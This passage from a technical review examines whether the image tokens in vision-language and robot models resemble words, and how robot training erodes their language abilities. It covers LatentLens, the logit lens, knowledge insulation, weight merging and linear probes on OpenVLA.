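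A linear map can rotate and stretch a space, but it can't separate two pictures that the encoder mapped to the same vector. Such a map works well only if the two spaces already have a similar layout. In the earlier toy example of the cup and the mug, the robot model's states were the language model's vectors rotated by 90 degrees. The linear map that turns (*x*, *y*) into (*y*, −*x*) rotates them back, which supplies the word alignment that was missing.

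Merullo and colleagues compared encoders trained with different amounts of language. They scored captions with CIDEr-D, which rewards informative words that also appear in human captions, and counted how often captions for animal photographs named the right animal.

| Encoder | Language in its training | Caption score on NoCaps | Right animal named |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Full captions | 43.9 | 59% |
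| NF-ResNet50 | Category labels | 28.5 | 43% |
| BEIT | None | 18.9 | 13% |
| NF-ResNet50, untrained | None | 5.0 | 0.4% |

CLIP with one linear layer even scored higher than MAGMA, which reached 38.7 after training on the same captions and also adapts the encoder and the language model. The comparison between encoders is not perfectly even, since CLIP supplied 144 vectors per picture, BEIT 196 and NF-ResNet50 only two.

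BEIT had learned by filling in hidden parts of unlabeled pictures. With BEIT's vectors, GPT-J rarely named the right animal, but its wrong answers were about as closely related to the right animal as the wrong answers it gave with CLIP's vectors. The linear map apparently conveyed that an animal was small, furry and lived in woods, but not that it was a squirrel. With four worked examples in the prompt, GPT-J correctly answered 31.7% of questions about pictures using BEIT's vectors and 37.0% with no picture. A version of BEIT that had also learned to classify pictures raised the caption score from 18.9 to 45.3, so the weakness came from the missing labels and not from the network's design.

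Part of the explanation is that a language model learns from text some of the same similarities that a vision model learns from images. Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025), in *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, tested whether captions that a text-only model represents as similar belong to pictures that the vision model DINOv2 represents as similar. The two partly matched, and the match improved when they told the language model to imagine seeing the scene and let it write 128 tokens about it. Telling it to imagine hearing the scene reduced the match with DINOv2 and increased the match with an encoder trained on sounds. Adding ten random visual words to each caption made the match worse, so visual vocabulary alone does not explain the effect. A projector can therefore use some similarity that exists before its training begins.

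### Three ways of putting words to an image vector

Researchers need a set of word vectors to find out which words an image vector is close to. They have used three different sets, and the results depend heavily on which one they choose.

The oldest method ranks every vocabulary entry by the cosine similarity between its input embedding and a hidden state *h*. But an input embedding represents a word without context, and the hidden states of later layers may have moved far from it.

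The logit lens uses the output side. It takes the step that normally turns the final hidden state into probabilities for the next word and applies it to a hidden state from any layer. With *u*ⱼ as the stored output vector for word *j*, this gives

*p*(word *j* | *h*) = exp(*u*ⱼ · *h*) / Σₖ exp(*u*ₖ · *h*).

*Logit Lens Supervision for Patch-Level Explanations in Vision-Language Models* (2026) applies this formula, called the logit lens, to individual image patches to find the word, such as "cat" or "bottle", that the model associates most strongly with each. The logit lens works best near the last layer, where the model normally uses the output vectors, and it tends to return the next word instead of the current one. For example, Krojer and colleagues found that it returned "potato" for an image patch containing the written word "couch".

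LatentLens, their own method, compares *h* with the hidden states of words inside sentences. The researchers run a large collection of sentences through the language model, store the hidden states of the words at several layers, and then find the stored states with the highest cosine similarity to *h*. Each match comes with its sentence, so a patch of a church tower may match the word "clocks" in "stone tower with gold clocks". The two states can come from different layers, so an image token at the input can match a word from layer 8.

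### LatentLens on 15 models

Krojer and colleagues built nine of their 15 VLMs by pairing each of three language models (OLMo-7B, Qwen2-7B and Llama 3 8B) with each of three encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2) and training only a three-layer projector for each pair. The other six were finished models with up to 72 billion parameters. The sentences were about 3 million short descriptions from Visual Genome, a dataset of annotated photographs.

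For each of the nine pairs, they took 100 patches from 100 pictures and retrieved the five words nearest to each patch at nine layers. GPT-5 then judged whether at least one of the five was related to the patch. A word counted as related if it named something visible in the patch or elsewhere in the picture, or if it was conceptually related to the patch. They tested the finished models in the same way and averaged the results over all models and layers.

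| Method | Compares an image token with | Tokens with a related word |
|---|---|---|
| Input embeddings | Words without context | 32% |
| Logit lens | Vectors for predicting the next word | 24% |
| LatentLens | Words inside sentences, at several layers | 68% |

The researchers also labelled 1,020 cases by hand and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4% of them, a Cohen's kappa of 0.68 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). That is respectable, but the test is lenient, since one loosely related word in five is enough to pass. The change during training is better evidence for the result. After 100 of 12,000 training steps, only about 12% of the image tokens in one model had a related word, compared with 71% at the end. The judge and the sentences were the same both times, so leniency can't account for most of the 71%.

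Most of the related words named something visible in the patch. Nearly half of the nearest words were nouns, about 5% in the early layers were colours, and fewer than 1% described shape or texture. Visual Genome's descriptions are weighted towards nouns, which may explain part of this. Still, a robot often needs to know a handle's shape more than its name, and LatentLens gives the least evidence of word alignment for shape and texture.

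Unexpectedly, image tokens at the language model's input were usually closest to words as represented in the middle layers, such as layer 8 or 16, rather than to the input embeddings. In Qwen2-7B with SigLIP, the closest words came from layer 16 whichever layer the image token was taken from. Krojer and colleagues call this the "Mid-Layer Leap". It would make sense if the encoder had already combined each part of the picture with its context, as the first layers do for the words in a sentence. The image tokens would then need little further processing. Consistent with this, their cosine similarity with their own starting vectors often stayed above 0.8 up to the middle layers, while for text tokens it often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. The leap also explains why the two older methods missed so much, since both compare image tokens with the network's input or output end.

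Some large models did worse, with Qwen2.5-VL-32B and LLaVA-NeXT-34B reaching only 33 to 35%, although Molmo-72B reached 78%. In a November 2026 update, Krojer and colleagues traced the largest drops to "hub neighbours", a few stored words that were nearest to most image tokens no matter what the picture showed. They corrected for this by putting every dimension on a common scale, separately for image and text vectors, by subtracting the dimension's mean and dividing by its standard deviation. For example, if image tokens average 50 in a dimension, with a standard deviation of 5, a value of 55 becomes 1. With this change, the two low-scoring large models and the smaller Qwen2-VL-7B stayed between roughly 50 and 80% at all layers. So the low scores came at least mostly from the measurement, and the 68% average probably understates the true figure.

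The researchers then varied the training of one pair, OLMo with CLIP, which had a baseline of 72.3%. A linear projector did as well as the three-layer one, in line with Merullo and colleagues' result. Training on short captions lowered the share by 2.5 percentage points. Changing the task had a much larger effect. When the researchers replaced captioning with asking whether an object was at the top or bottom of the picture, the share fell by 34 points, or by 30 if the language model could adapt as well. The few related words that remained were generic ones such as "upper" and "background".

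This result is a reason for concern in robotics, because robot training also rewards locating things rather than describing them. However, it may not hold for VLAs, because the projector in this experiment was trained from scratch, whereas a VLA's projector has usually learned from captions first. Experiments on VLAs are needed to show how robot training affects what the projector learned from captions.

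### How much of the image carries meaning

In *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) sorted the image tokens of LLaVA-1.5 and similar models into three groups. "Sink" tokens are almost identical for every picture, with cosine similarities above 0.95 between pictures. "Dead" tokens also hardly vary, and they receive little attention from the model. Only the "alive" tokens, about 60% of the total, carry information about the particular picture.

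Removing tokens confirmed this. LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 52.7 points over a range of tests. Removing its dead tokens, about 30% of all image tokens, raised the average to 53.7, while removing the same number of randomly chosen other tokens lowered it to 50.1.

Fan and colleagues also counted how many patches inside an object's outline had the object's label among their five nearest input embeddings. About 2% did at the input, and about 10% did after the seventh layer. These figures are far below 68%, but this test is much stricter. A patch of a dog's ear with "fur" and "brown" as its nearest words would fail it but pass the other test. It also uses input embeddings, which are a poor match for image tokens according to LatentLens. The dead and sink tokens are harder to reconcile with the 68% figure. LatentLens found related words for 55 to 62% of the image tokens in LLaVA-1.5-7B, which is close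 to the share of alive tokens, but it isn't clear whether these are the same tokens.

A single patch can hold several facts. Fan and colleagues drew small objects that each fitted into one patch. The model recognised six objects and also gave the right colour and number for five of them. When the background and object differed in colour, the model often named the background's colour instead. That would be a serious fault in a robot that has to pick a red block from a blue tray.

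The two groups agree about the middle layers. When Fan and colleagues retrained LLaVA to receive its image tokens at layer 5, skipping the earlier layers, its average score rose slightly, from 52.7 to 53.3. But when they stopped image tokens from exchanging information with each other inside the language model, the score for finding the object that a phrase describes fell from 54.0 to 37.2, while scores on general questions about pictures were unaffected. Word-like content seems to be present when the image tokens enter the language model, while part of the spatial information that a robot arm needs forms later.

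### The semantic hub hypothesis

If image tokens match words, the language model may be using one shared space for everything it processes. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, proposed this idea and took its name from neuroscience, where the "hub" is a brain region thought to connect what people know from sight, hearing and other senses. In a language model, the hypothesis predicts that an input of one kind is closer to a matching input of another kind than to one that doesn't match. For a picture and its caption,

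sim(picture, its caption) > sim(picture, another caption),

where sim is the cosine similarity of the hidden states at the same layer. The second part of the hypothesis is that the main language of the training data, usually English, anchors the shared space. For example, from layer 17 almost to the end, Llama 3's hidden states for Chinese text were closer to the English word for what came next than to the Chinese one.

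The first prediction held for the VLMs LLaVA and Chameleon on 1,000 pictures with captions, and for the audio model SALMONN on 1,000 labelled sound clips. The match with individual words was looser. Wu and colleagues showed LLaVA plain red, green, blue and black pictures and applied the logit lens to each patch. At the best layers, the correct colour word ranked first in the whole vocabulary a little over 20% of the time. This may be an underestimate, because LatentLens suggests that the logit lens would miss many matches.

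Wu and colleagues also tested for causal use, which LatentLens did not. They gave Chameleon pictures with two colours and replaced the hidden states of one colour's patches with the output vector for a new colour word minus the one for the old colour word. When asked which two colours the picture contained, Chameleon named the new colour and still named the untouched one correctly in more than 80% of cases at the best layer. In SALMONN, they used the vectors for another animal's name to change the states for an animal's sound, and the answer to "Is this animal a mammal?" shifted accordingly.

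These experiments show that a model can use a word vector in place of an image or a sound. They don't show that it normally relies on word-like states there, because the replacement overwrote whatever the image tokens had contained. There were also only 48 colour combinations, and Chameleon could not reliably recognise colours beyond the four.

### What is known about robot models

LatentLens studied VLMs that write captions and answer questions, none of which controlled a robot. Krojer and colleagues state that they did not examine whether the words they found affect what a model does. As of early December 2026, no published study seems to have applied LatentLens or the logit lens to the image tokens of a VLA.

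The older comparison with input embeddings should at least be possible. *Bring My Cup! Personalizing Vision-Language-Action Models with Visual Attentive Prompting* (2025) compared the word embeddings of PaliGemma, a VLM from Google, with those of robot models built on it. They were practically unchanged in a version of π0, and their average cosine similarity to the originals was still about 0.95 in versions of π0.5, so the word vectors have barely moved. Nobody has reported whether the image tokens still lie near them. *VLA-Trace* (Shi, Ren and colleagues, 2026) compared image and text states inside π0.5 and OpenVLA, but as whole sets, which tests for shared geometry and not for closeness to particular words.

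*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026), which covers π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, comes closest to a behavioural test. The researchers ran a model on one scene, copied some of its hidden states into a run on another scene, and measured how far the planned movement shifted. In one pair of scenes, the instruction changed from "Pick up the apple" to "Pick up the banana" and the two fruits swapped places. In the early layers, image tokens affected the movement by carrying visual information. In the early and middle layers, the word for the object determined which object the arm went for. By the later layers, information about the target's location had moved into other text tokens and, in π0.5, also into image tokens.

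A VLA's image tokens influence its movements, but this study did not check whether the tokens resemble words. It also found that the action expert depends mainly on a narrow band of middle-to-late layers. In MolmoBot, replacing only what the expert received from layer 24 of 36 shifted the movement more than halfway towards the other object. Any resemblance to words at the input can affect the arm only through what the layers in between compute from it.

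### Joint readings, touch, force and sound

Developers have three main options for proprioception, and each gives the language backbone a different kind of access to the robot's posture.

Developers can give the model sensor readings as text. Physical Intelligence's public code for π0.5 has a setting that scales each reading to between −1 and 1, divides that range into 256 bins and puts the bin's number in the prompt. A scaled reading of 0.249 becomes "159" and one of 0.252 becomes "160". The tokenizer splits numbers into digits, so two almost identical postures can differ in two of three tokens. Training on text may help the model treat them as neighbours. In Llama models, Wu and colleagues found similar hidden states for "5+3" and "five plus three", and to some extent for other sums with the same value. Their finding concerns numbers rather than descriptions of posture, and it remains untested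 whether the hidden state for a nearly closed gripper's reading comes to lie near the one for "closed". The version of π0.5 that Shi and colleagues analysed received images and the instruction but no joint readings in its prompt.

The second option is a small network that turns the readings into a continuous vector, which takes the place of a word in the sequence. PaLM-E did this with numerical descriptions of the scene, such as the positions of objects, and OpenVLA-OFT can do it with joint readings. Similar readings then produce similar vectors, and the readings aren't rounded. Because PaLM-E produced text, training pushed its vectors to help the model choose words. OpenVLA-OFT produces only movements, so its training doesn't push the vector for a bent elbow towards the word "bent", and the top-or-bottom experiment with LatentLens gives little reason to expect the vector to end up there.

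Finally, the readings can bypass the language model and go directly to the action expert, as in MolmoBot and π0. In π0, the backbone's image and instruction tokens cannot use them. In such a design, the backbone can form a language-like representation of the joint angles only from what it can infer by seeing the arm on camera. This may be sensible, since exact angles matter most to the part that computes exact movements.

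Touch and force readings have been added in the same ways. Octopi (2024) passes pictures from a camera-based touch sensor through an encoder and a projector into a language model, which describes how hard or rough an object is. ForceVLA (2025) combines force-sensor readings with the backbone's output only when it generates the movement. FuSe (2025) trains robot models on touch and sound with an extra objective that ties these signals to verbal descriptions, because recordings with such sensors are scarce and language gives the model something familiar to connect them to. All three show that the signals are useful, but none shows which words, if any, the resulting hidden states are close to. SALMONN provides that evidence for sound, though not in a robot.

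### Turning the camera view into captions

LangNav, a navigation system from MIT and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, gives its language model sentences instead of image vectors, so the question of what those vectors resemble does not arise. According to MIT's *Researchers use large language models to help robots navigate* (2024), a captioning model describes what is visible in each direction, for instance a door with a potted plant 30 degrees to the left and a small office behind. The language model uses these captions and the instruction to choose where to go. It also writes a caption of what the robot should see next, which is added to the record of the route.

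Text is easy to generate, so the researchers could produce 10,000 artificial routes from 10 real ones. A description of a simulated room reads much like one of a real room, even if the two images look quite different, which could help a system trained in simulation work in a real building. When the robot gets lost, people can check the captions for missing details.

The system did not outperform systems that use visual features directly. Captions lose information, such as depth, that the language model can't recover. Adding captions to visual features improved navigation over visual features alone, so the captions contributed something that the features lacked or that the system could not easily extract from them. Navigation also suits this approach unusually well because the robot only has to choose between a few directions. A caption of reasonable length would not contain enough detail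 to work out that a gripper should move forward by 10.125 mm.

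## How training on robot data changes word-related structure

A VLA does almost all of its learning about words before robot training. The robot recordings add only short instructions, and training on the recordings usually adjusts every weight in the backbone to make movements more accurate. Afterwards, the weights still contain many recognisable concepts, but the hidden states have shifted and many models can no longer answer simple questions about a picture. These results are compatible because a network can keep concepts in its weights but use them differently or not at all.

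### Words in the feed-forward weights

Feed-forward layers are a convenient place to look for leftover vocabulary, because each unit's direction is fixed and only its activity depends on the input. If *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the activity of unit *i* on input *x*, and *w*ᵢ is its direction, the layer's output is

FFN(*x*) = *f*₁(*x*)*w*₁ + *f*₂(*x*)*w*₂ + … + *f*ₘ(*x*)*w*ₘ.

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) call these fixed directions value vectors in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*. A value vector contains as many numbers as a hidden state, so they could apply the logit lens to it and see which vocabulary entries scored highest. They preferred this method to sparse autoencoders because it needs no robot recordings. Sparse autoencoders are networks that learn from large amounts of data to split hidden states into interpretable features.

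They compared PaliGemma with a robot model built on it. They call the robot model π0, but its vocabulary contains action tokens, so it must be π0-FAST, the version that outputs FAST tokens and has no action expert. They drew 10 value vectors at random from each of the 18 layers of both models and examined the 30 highest-scoring tokens for each vector. They counted a vector as meaningful if at least four of the 30 tokens shared a pattern. They labelled the pattern non-semantic if a shallow rule explained it, such as the tokens having the same first three letters.

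| Model | Layer | Highest-scoring tokens | Pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 6 | pixabay, gettyimages, shutterstock | Picture websites |
| PaliGemma | 14 | mouse, keyboard, keys, clavier | Mice and keyboards |
| π0-FAST | 1 | Action tokens | Action tokens |
| π0-FAST | 15 | tough, strength, toughest, strong | Strength |
| π0-FAST | 18 | javier, jorge, alberto, felipe | Given names |

Patterns were similarly common in the two models, and many were semantic. Häon and colleagues estimate that training rewired less than 25% of the feed-forward units for actions. They also counted the action tokens among each vector's top 100 tokens in both π0-FAST and OpenVLA. The share was highest in the last layer but was at least a few percent in every layer. This is more than expected by chance in OpenVLA, where the 256 action tokens make up 0.8% of the vocabulary. They conclude that the models have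 no sharp boundary between early layers that deal with the task and late layers that deal with control.

Further training on data from one kind of robot changed the word tokens even less. Häon and colleagues compared π0-FAST with a version fine-tuned on DROID, a large set of recordings from one standard robot arm. Nearly all of the most significant changes in the value vectors' top tokens involved action tokens; some became much more common and others rarer. The 200 most frequent tokens in DROID's instructions appeared among the top tokens only about 1.2 times as often as before.

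The sample behind the comparison with PaliGemma is small. PaliGemma's language model has 16,384 units in each of its 18 layers, or about 295,000 value vectors, and the researchers labelled 180 by hand. If about half the vectors in each model are meaningful, two samples of 180 can differ by ten percentage points by chance, so the researchers could have missed a moderate loss. For a single layer, with ten vectors from each model, the difference can be more than 40 points. Four related tokens out of 30 is also a low bar for counting a vector as meaningful, although it was equally low for both models.

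Even with a larger sample, value vectors would show only what a unit contributes when it is active, and other weights determine when that happens. Robot training could make the "strength" unit respond to entirely different scenes, or leave it permanently inactive, without changing its top tokens. Training corrects a value vector in proportion to the unit's activity, so a unit that robot data never activates keeps its old words more or less indefinitely. Some of the preserved vocabulary, such as a list of Spanish given names in the last layer of one robot model, may therefore have survived because the robot never uses it.

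### How far the hidden states drift

Hidden states come closer to what a model does with its weights, because they exist only when it processes an input. Shi and colleagues followed them through three stages: the original VLM, the VLA after general robot training, and the VLA after fine-tuning on LIBERO. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), a measure of shared geometry. Let each row of a table *X* be one model's state for one sample, and let *Y* hold the other model's states for the same samples. After subtracting each column's mean,

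CKA(*X*, *Y*) = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries. The result is 1 if both models arrange the samples in the same way, even if one arrangement is a rotated or enlarged copy of the other, and 0 if the two arrangements have no linear relation.

A low value does not mean that the old information is gone. Suppose a model represents four objects by one number for their kind, which is 1 for a cup and a mug and −1 for a plate and a bowl. Robot training keeps this number and adds a second one for position, 2 for the cup and the plate on the left and −2 for the mug and the bowl on the right. Then *X*ᵀ*X* is 4, *X*ᵀ*Y* is (4, 0), and *Y*ᵀ*Y* has 4 and 16 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere, so

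CKA = 16 / (4 × √(4² + 16²)) ≈ 0.24.

A linear probe could still separate drinking vessels from dishes without error. CKA fell because position came to account for most of the differences between the states.

For each sample, Shi and colleagues averaged the hidden states over the image tokens, over the text tokens, and over both. They used CKA to compare each layer at two stages of training, then averaged the results over the layers. In π0.5, the text states changed much more than the image or combined states. In OpenVLA, the text states stayed fairly stable, while the image and combined states changed most.

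The result for π0.5 is consistent with the earlier finding that its word embeddings had barely changed, because the embeddings are only the input to the first layer and later layers can process them in new ways. Shi and colleagues think that π0.5 turns its text states into features for controlling the task. In OpenVLA, the instruction cannot affect the image tokens, so the change in their states must come from how the model processes the picture itself.

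The size of these shifts is harder to judge because Shi and colleagues did not compute CKA for random features or shuffled samples, which would have shown how high unrelated models score. They also caution that the values depend on the dataset and on how they averaged the tokens. Averaging merges the state for "bowl" with the states for "the" and "on", so the study can't show whether individual words moved away from their old neighbours or the whole instruction shifted together.

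### Models that stop answering

The loss is most obvious when researchers test a robot model on the tasks it did before robot training. In *Bring Back Language to Actions*, Aissi, Sigaud and colleagues (2026) tested PaliGemma and two robot models derived from it on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs, and on captioning everyday scenes. They scored the captions with ROUGE-L, which measures overlap with human-written captions.

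| Model | Questions answered correctly | Caption score |
|---|---|---|
| PaliGemma | 53.8% | 33.6 |
| π0-FAST | 9.9% | 1.2 |
| π0.5 | 8.2% | 9.4 |

Hancock, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Actions as Language*, found an even steeper fall in OpenVLA. Its base model, Prismatic, scored 42.5 on TextVQA, which asks about writing in pictures. OpenVLA scored 0 on that test and on nine of the other eleven. *TwinBrainVLA* (2026) reports that, after training only on robot data, the VLM Qwen3-VL dropped from 88.87% to 0.04% on POPE, which tests whether a model can tell which objects are in a picture.

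POPE asks yes-or-no questions, so a model that answered without seeing the picture would get about half of them right. A score of 0.04% means that the model had almost entirely stopped producing a usable "yes" or "no". OpenVLA scored 0 on the English version of MMBench, a multiple-choice test, but 43.0 on the Chinese version, where Prismatic had scored 55.7. Losing the ability to recognise what is in a picture would be unlikely to reduce only the English score to 0. Robot training teaches a model to respond to a picture and a sentence with action tokens, and such a model can fail a language test while still recognising everything in the picture. This is consistent with Aissi and colleagues' finding that π0.5 still produced fitting words such as "Kitchen pan" and "Robot" but could no longer build a coherent description from them.

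Output format can't explain all of the loss, though. *Don't Blind Your VLA* (2025) compared OpenVLA with Prismatic across several domains of knowledge. OpenVLA did considerably worse in nearly all of them, and worst on traffic signs, arrows, public information signs and weather symbols, but it did about as well on colours. A broken output format would have affected colours too. The study's explanation is that robot recordings often require a model to tell colours apart but almost never to read a road sign. On this account, a model keeps the word-related knowledge that its new task uses and loses much of the rest.

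### Shielding the backbone

Freezing the backbone would preserve its knowledge, but the robot then performs badly. When Driess, Springenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge Insulating Vision-Language-Action Models*, trained only the new robot-specific parts of a model, it scored 0% at folding shirts. PaliGemma's original hidden states evidently lacked something the action expert needed. Training everything together has a different drawback, because a new action expert starts from random weights and its early errors cause large, fairly meaningless corrections to a backbone that already works.

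Driess and colleagues' remedy, knowledge insulation, blocks these corrections, much as in π0.7. In the attention that connects the expert to the backbone, they replaced the backbone's keys *k* and values *v* with sg(*k*) and sg(*v*), where sg, for "stop-gradient", leaves a number unchanged when the model runs but treats it as a constant when training computes corrections. The backbone instead learns about movement by predicting the same actions, encoded as FAST tokens. The developers also mixed in captions, questions about pictures and other web data, a practice known as co-training. According to *Are Foundation Models the Route to Full-Stack Transfer in Robotics?* (2026), Physical Intelligence trains the backbone and expert of its later model π0.6 together in this way.

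The insulated model cleared tables about as well as π0, which needed 7.5 times as many training steps. It also followed instructions better. When told to put a spoon in a bin, π0 picked up a piece of trash instead. The advantage was less certain on the DROID robot, where the insulated model scored 0.55 ± 0.09 and π0 scored 0.49 ± 0.09. A model without the block could also follow instructions well when its training included web data, so the experiments do not show that both measures are always necessary. The web data was particularly important for objects that the robot had never handled.

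Hancock, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Should the Action Expert Train the VLM?*, separated the two effects that knowledge insulation combines. They trained four versions, with and without the block and with and without FAST tokens for the backbone to predict, and kept question-answering data in all of them. The table shows average progress on three simulated tasks, with 50 attempts per task, for their reconstruction of π0.5 and for MolmoAct2.

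| Expert's corrections | Backbone predicts FAST tokens | π0.5 reconstruction | MolmoAct2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocked | Yes | 19.5% | 22.0% |
| Allowed | Yes | 30.7% | 24.3% |
| Blocked | No | 10.3% | 14.5% |
| Allowed | No | 32.9% | 36.5% |

In every pair, the robot did better when the expert could change the backbone. Blocking those changes hurt performance most when the backbone had no action tokens to predict, because it then received no direct training signal about future movements. The block did not clearly protect language either. In a driving version of the experiment, the model writes a short reason before it steers. When the model also predicted action tokens, a separate judging model accepted 64.7% of its reasons with the block and 64.9% without it.

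This seriously challenges insulation as a default, but each version was trained only once, so chance could explain the smaller differences. Driving explanations are also a narrow test of language. The Driess and Hancock tests measured what the models did or wrote, but not whether their hidden states had stayed close to words.

Co-training does not reliably prevent the loss either. π0.5 was trained partly on web data but still answered only 8.2% of Aissi and colleagues' questions. *TwinBrainVLA* also reports a sharp decline after training on equal amounts of robot data and picture questions. However, MolmoAct, another co-trained model, kept a score of 57.5 on TextVQA. The data mixture and the rest of the training recipe seem to matter more than whether a model is co-trained.

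Another option is to change the backbone less. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to each weight matrix. Hancock, Wu and colleagues used this method to train Gemma 3, a VLM from Google, on movements described in words, and the resulting model kept more than 85% of Gemma 3's abilities.

### Putting the old weights back

Aissi and colleagues started from a robot model that had already lost its language and tried to restore it. For each weight matrix, they subtracted the VLM's weights from the robot model's to get the change Δ that robot training had made. Singular value decomposition rewrites this change as a sum of simple components, ordered by size. They then built a merged model,

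*W*(merged) = *W*(VLM) + Σₖ αₖσₖ*u*ₖ*v*ₖᵀ,

in which σₖ is the size of component *k*, *u*ₖ and *v*ₖ are its directions, and αₖ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much of the component to keep. With every α at 0 the result is the VLM, and with every α at 1 it is the robot model's backbone. They left both models' weights alone and trained only the α values, about 380,000 of them, to reproduce PaliGemma's captions and the robot model's actions.

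For π0.5, the merged model answered 48.7% of VQAv2 questions correctly, not far below PaliGemma's 53.8%. It averaged 90% success on three LIBERO suites, compared with 91% for π0.5 itself. Simpler mixtures failed, such as an even average of PaliGemma and π0-FAST, which answered 21.7% of the questions correctly and never completed a LIBERO task.

The experiment shows that one set of weights of this size can handle language and still move a robot well. Because PaliGemma supplied the restored language, the result can't tell us whether π0.5 still had any of its own. The coefficients also came from LIBERO data, and Aissi and colleagues tested the movements only in simulation.

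They also examined how many components the movements need. The merged model completed no tasks with the 16 largest components per matrix and 64% with 256, and it needed 1,024 to exceed 90%. The changes from robot training are therefore spread thinly over many directions. Häon and colleagues' vocabulary analysis could easily miss such changes, because a small shift in a value vector can leave its top 30 tokens unchanged.

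### Preserved words and the movements of the arm

A robot model can retain its knowledge of words without reliably applying it to its movements. Hancock, Wu and colleagues trained a second version of their Gemma model on the same data with the same method, but replaced the digits in the movement commands with ten rarely used tokens. The two versions scored about equally on TextVQA, a test of questions about pictures (64.9 and 64.2). The researchers then told the robot to pick up the item above a picture of Ash Ketchum, a cartoon character who does not appear in the robot data. The version that wrote ordinary digits succeeded in 60% of 30 attempts, and the version with the rare tokens in 30%.

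Conversely, π0.5 can barely describe a picture, yet it succeeds at 90% of the tasks in LIBERO's Goal suite, where only the instruction distinguishes one task from another. To succeed, a model only has to tell ten familiar sentences apart, which it could do by treating them as arbitrary labels, without understanding them.

Testing whether the words matter requires changing them inside the model, or blocking access to them, and watching the arm. Häon and colleagues activated units for "low", and a real robot carried a toy closer to the table. Shi and colleagues blocked attention to text tokens. The results of such tests are likely to be mixed. Driess and colleagues report that even their insulated model sometimes ignores instructions, and they suspect correlations in the training data. If the picture alone is usually enough to predict what the human operator did next, ignoring the instruction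 barely increases the model's training error, and protecting the backbone's vocabulary does not change that. *LangForce* (2026) addresses this cause with a training objective that rewards actions for depending on the instruction. On four simulated tasks, the full method raised average success from 55.2% to 66.5%, and the model could still hold a conversation afterwards.

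## Reading facts about the scene and the task from hidden states

OpenVLA outputs only movements, so it can't answer questions such as whether the bowl is on the plate. Researchers train linear probes to read such facts from its hidden states, and the probes usually succeed. The states clearly contain some information about the scene, but the probes in the best-known experiment could have reached high accuracy even if the states contained very little. Comparisons between whole networks suggest that representations of action and language share some geometry, though the evidence so far covers only written instructions.

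### Training a linear probe

To train a probe, a researcher runs the robot model, saves a hidden state *h* from each frame, and labels the frame according to whether the fact is true. The probe computes

*p* = σ(*w* · *h* + *b*),

where *w* contains one weight for each number in the hidden state, *b* is a single extra number, and σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) converts any number to a probability. Suppose a toy hidden state has two numbers, *w* is (2, −1) and *b* is −1. The state (2, 1) then gives σ(2), a probability of 0.88, and the state (0, 1) gives σ(−2), or 0.12. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to raise the probability of the correct labels and leaves the robot model's own weights alone.

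To read a quantity such as a distance, the researcher omits σ and uses the weighted sum directly. The usual score is *R*², the share of the variation in the quantity that the probe predicts. It is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a probe that does no better than always predicting the average.

If the probe works on new recordings, a weighted sum can recover the fact from the hidden state. The state may still not be word-aligned, because the direction *w* that best detects a closed gripper could be at right angles to the model's vector for "closed".

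A probe can also learn a task by itself. With 4,096 weights and *b*, it can split almost any set of 4,097 hidden states into any two groups. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposes a way to measure this. Hewitt and Liang trained probes to read parts of speech from ELMo, an early language model. As a control task, they assigned each word a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word occurred. ELMo can't have learned these labels, so a probe can predict them only by memorising the label for each word.

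| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random labels | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small network with one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The more complex probe was hardly better at the real task but much better at memorising random labels, so its accuracy is weaker evidence about ELMo. The control can also change which layer looks best. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the gap between their accuracy on real and random labels was wider on the second (31.4 points against 26.0).

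*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) accepts the need for baselines but objects to using the control task as one. "Love" can be a noun or a verb, so identifying its part of speech requires context, whereas in the control task it always has the same label. The control task is therefore best solved by pure memorisation, which makes the task quite unlike natural language.

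Another possibility is that the information was easy to read before the network processed it. *CueClash* (2026) reports a linear probe that predicts the relative depth of objects from the hidden states of Qwen3-VL-4B, a VLM, with an *R*² of 0.93. The same probe reached 0.87 when given exact 2D measurements from the image instead of hidden states, and a more flexible method with the measurements of every object reached 0.95. So the hidden states contained about as much information about the layout as careful measurement of the image would give.

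A probe may also simply recognise test scenes that resemble its training scenes. *Co-Occurrence Priors Override Visual Spatial Evidence* (2026), a study of hazard detection on building sites, avoids this by testing its probe for spatial relations only on scenes absent from training. Even when a probe works on new scenes, the model may not use the information the probe reads. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) could read the requested object from two robot models that mostly reached for a different one.

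### Sixty-six probes on OpenVLA

In *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, Lu, Li and colleagues (2025) looked in OpenVLA for the kind of facts that a traditional robot program stores as symbols, such as on(bowl, plate). They used a version fine-tuned on LIBERO's Spatial suite, in which the robot always moves a black bowl to a plate. They collected five successful episodes for each of the suite's ten tasks.

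At every frame, detector programs determined which of 236 facts were true. Of these, 224 were about objects, for example whether one was on, inside, behind or to the left of another, or whether a drawer was open. The other 12 were about actions, namely whether the gripper held an object and which object the arm should move towards next.

OpenVLA's language model has 32 layers, and its input provides a 33rd set of hidden states. Lu and colleagues trained one probe for object facts and one for action facts on each set, for a total of 66 probes. Each probe has a separate row of weights for every fact. They put whole episodes into either the training data or the test data, so a probe could not score well just because it had been trained on other frames from the same episode. They also dropped facts that were true in fewer than 1% or more than 99% of the training frames, which removed all facts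 about whether objects were on the table or whether the stove was on.

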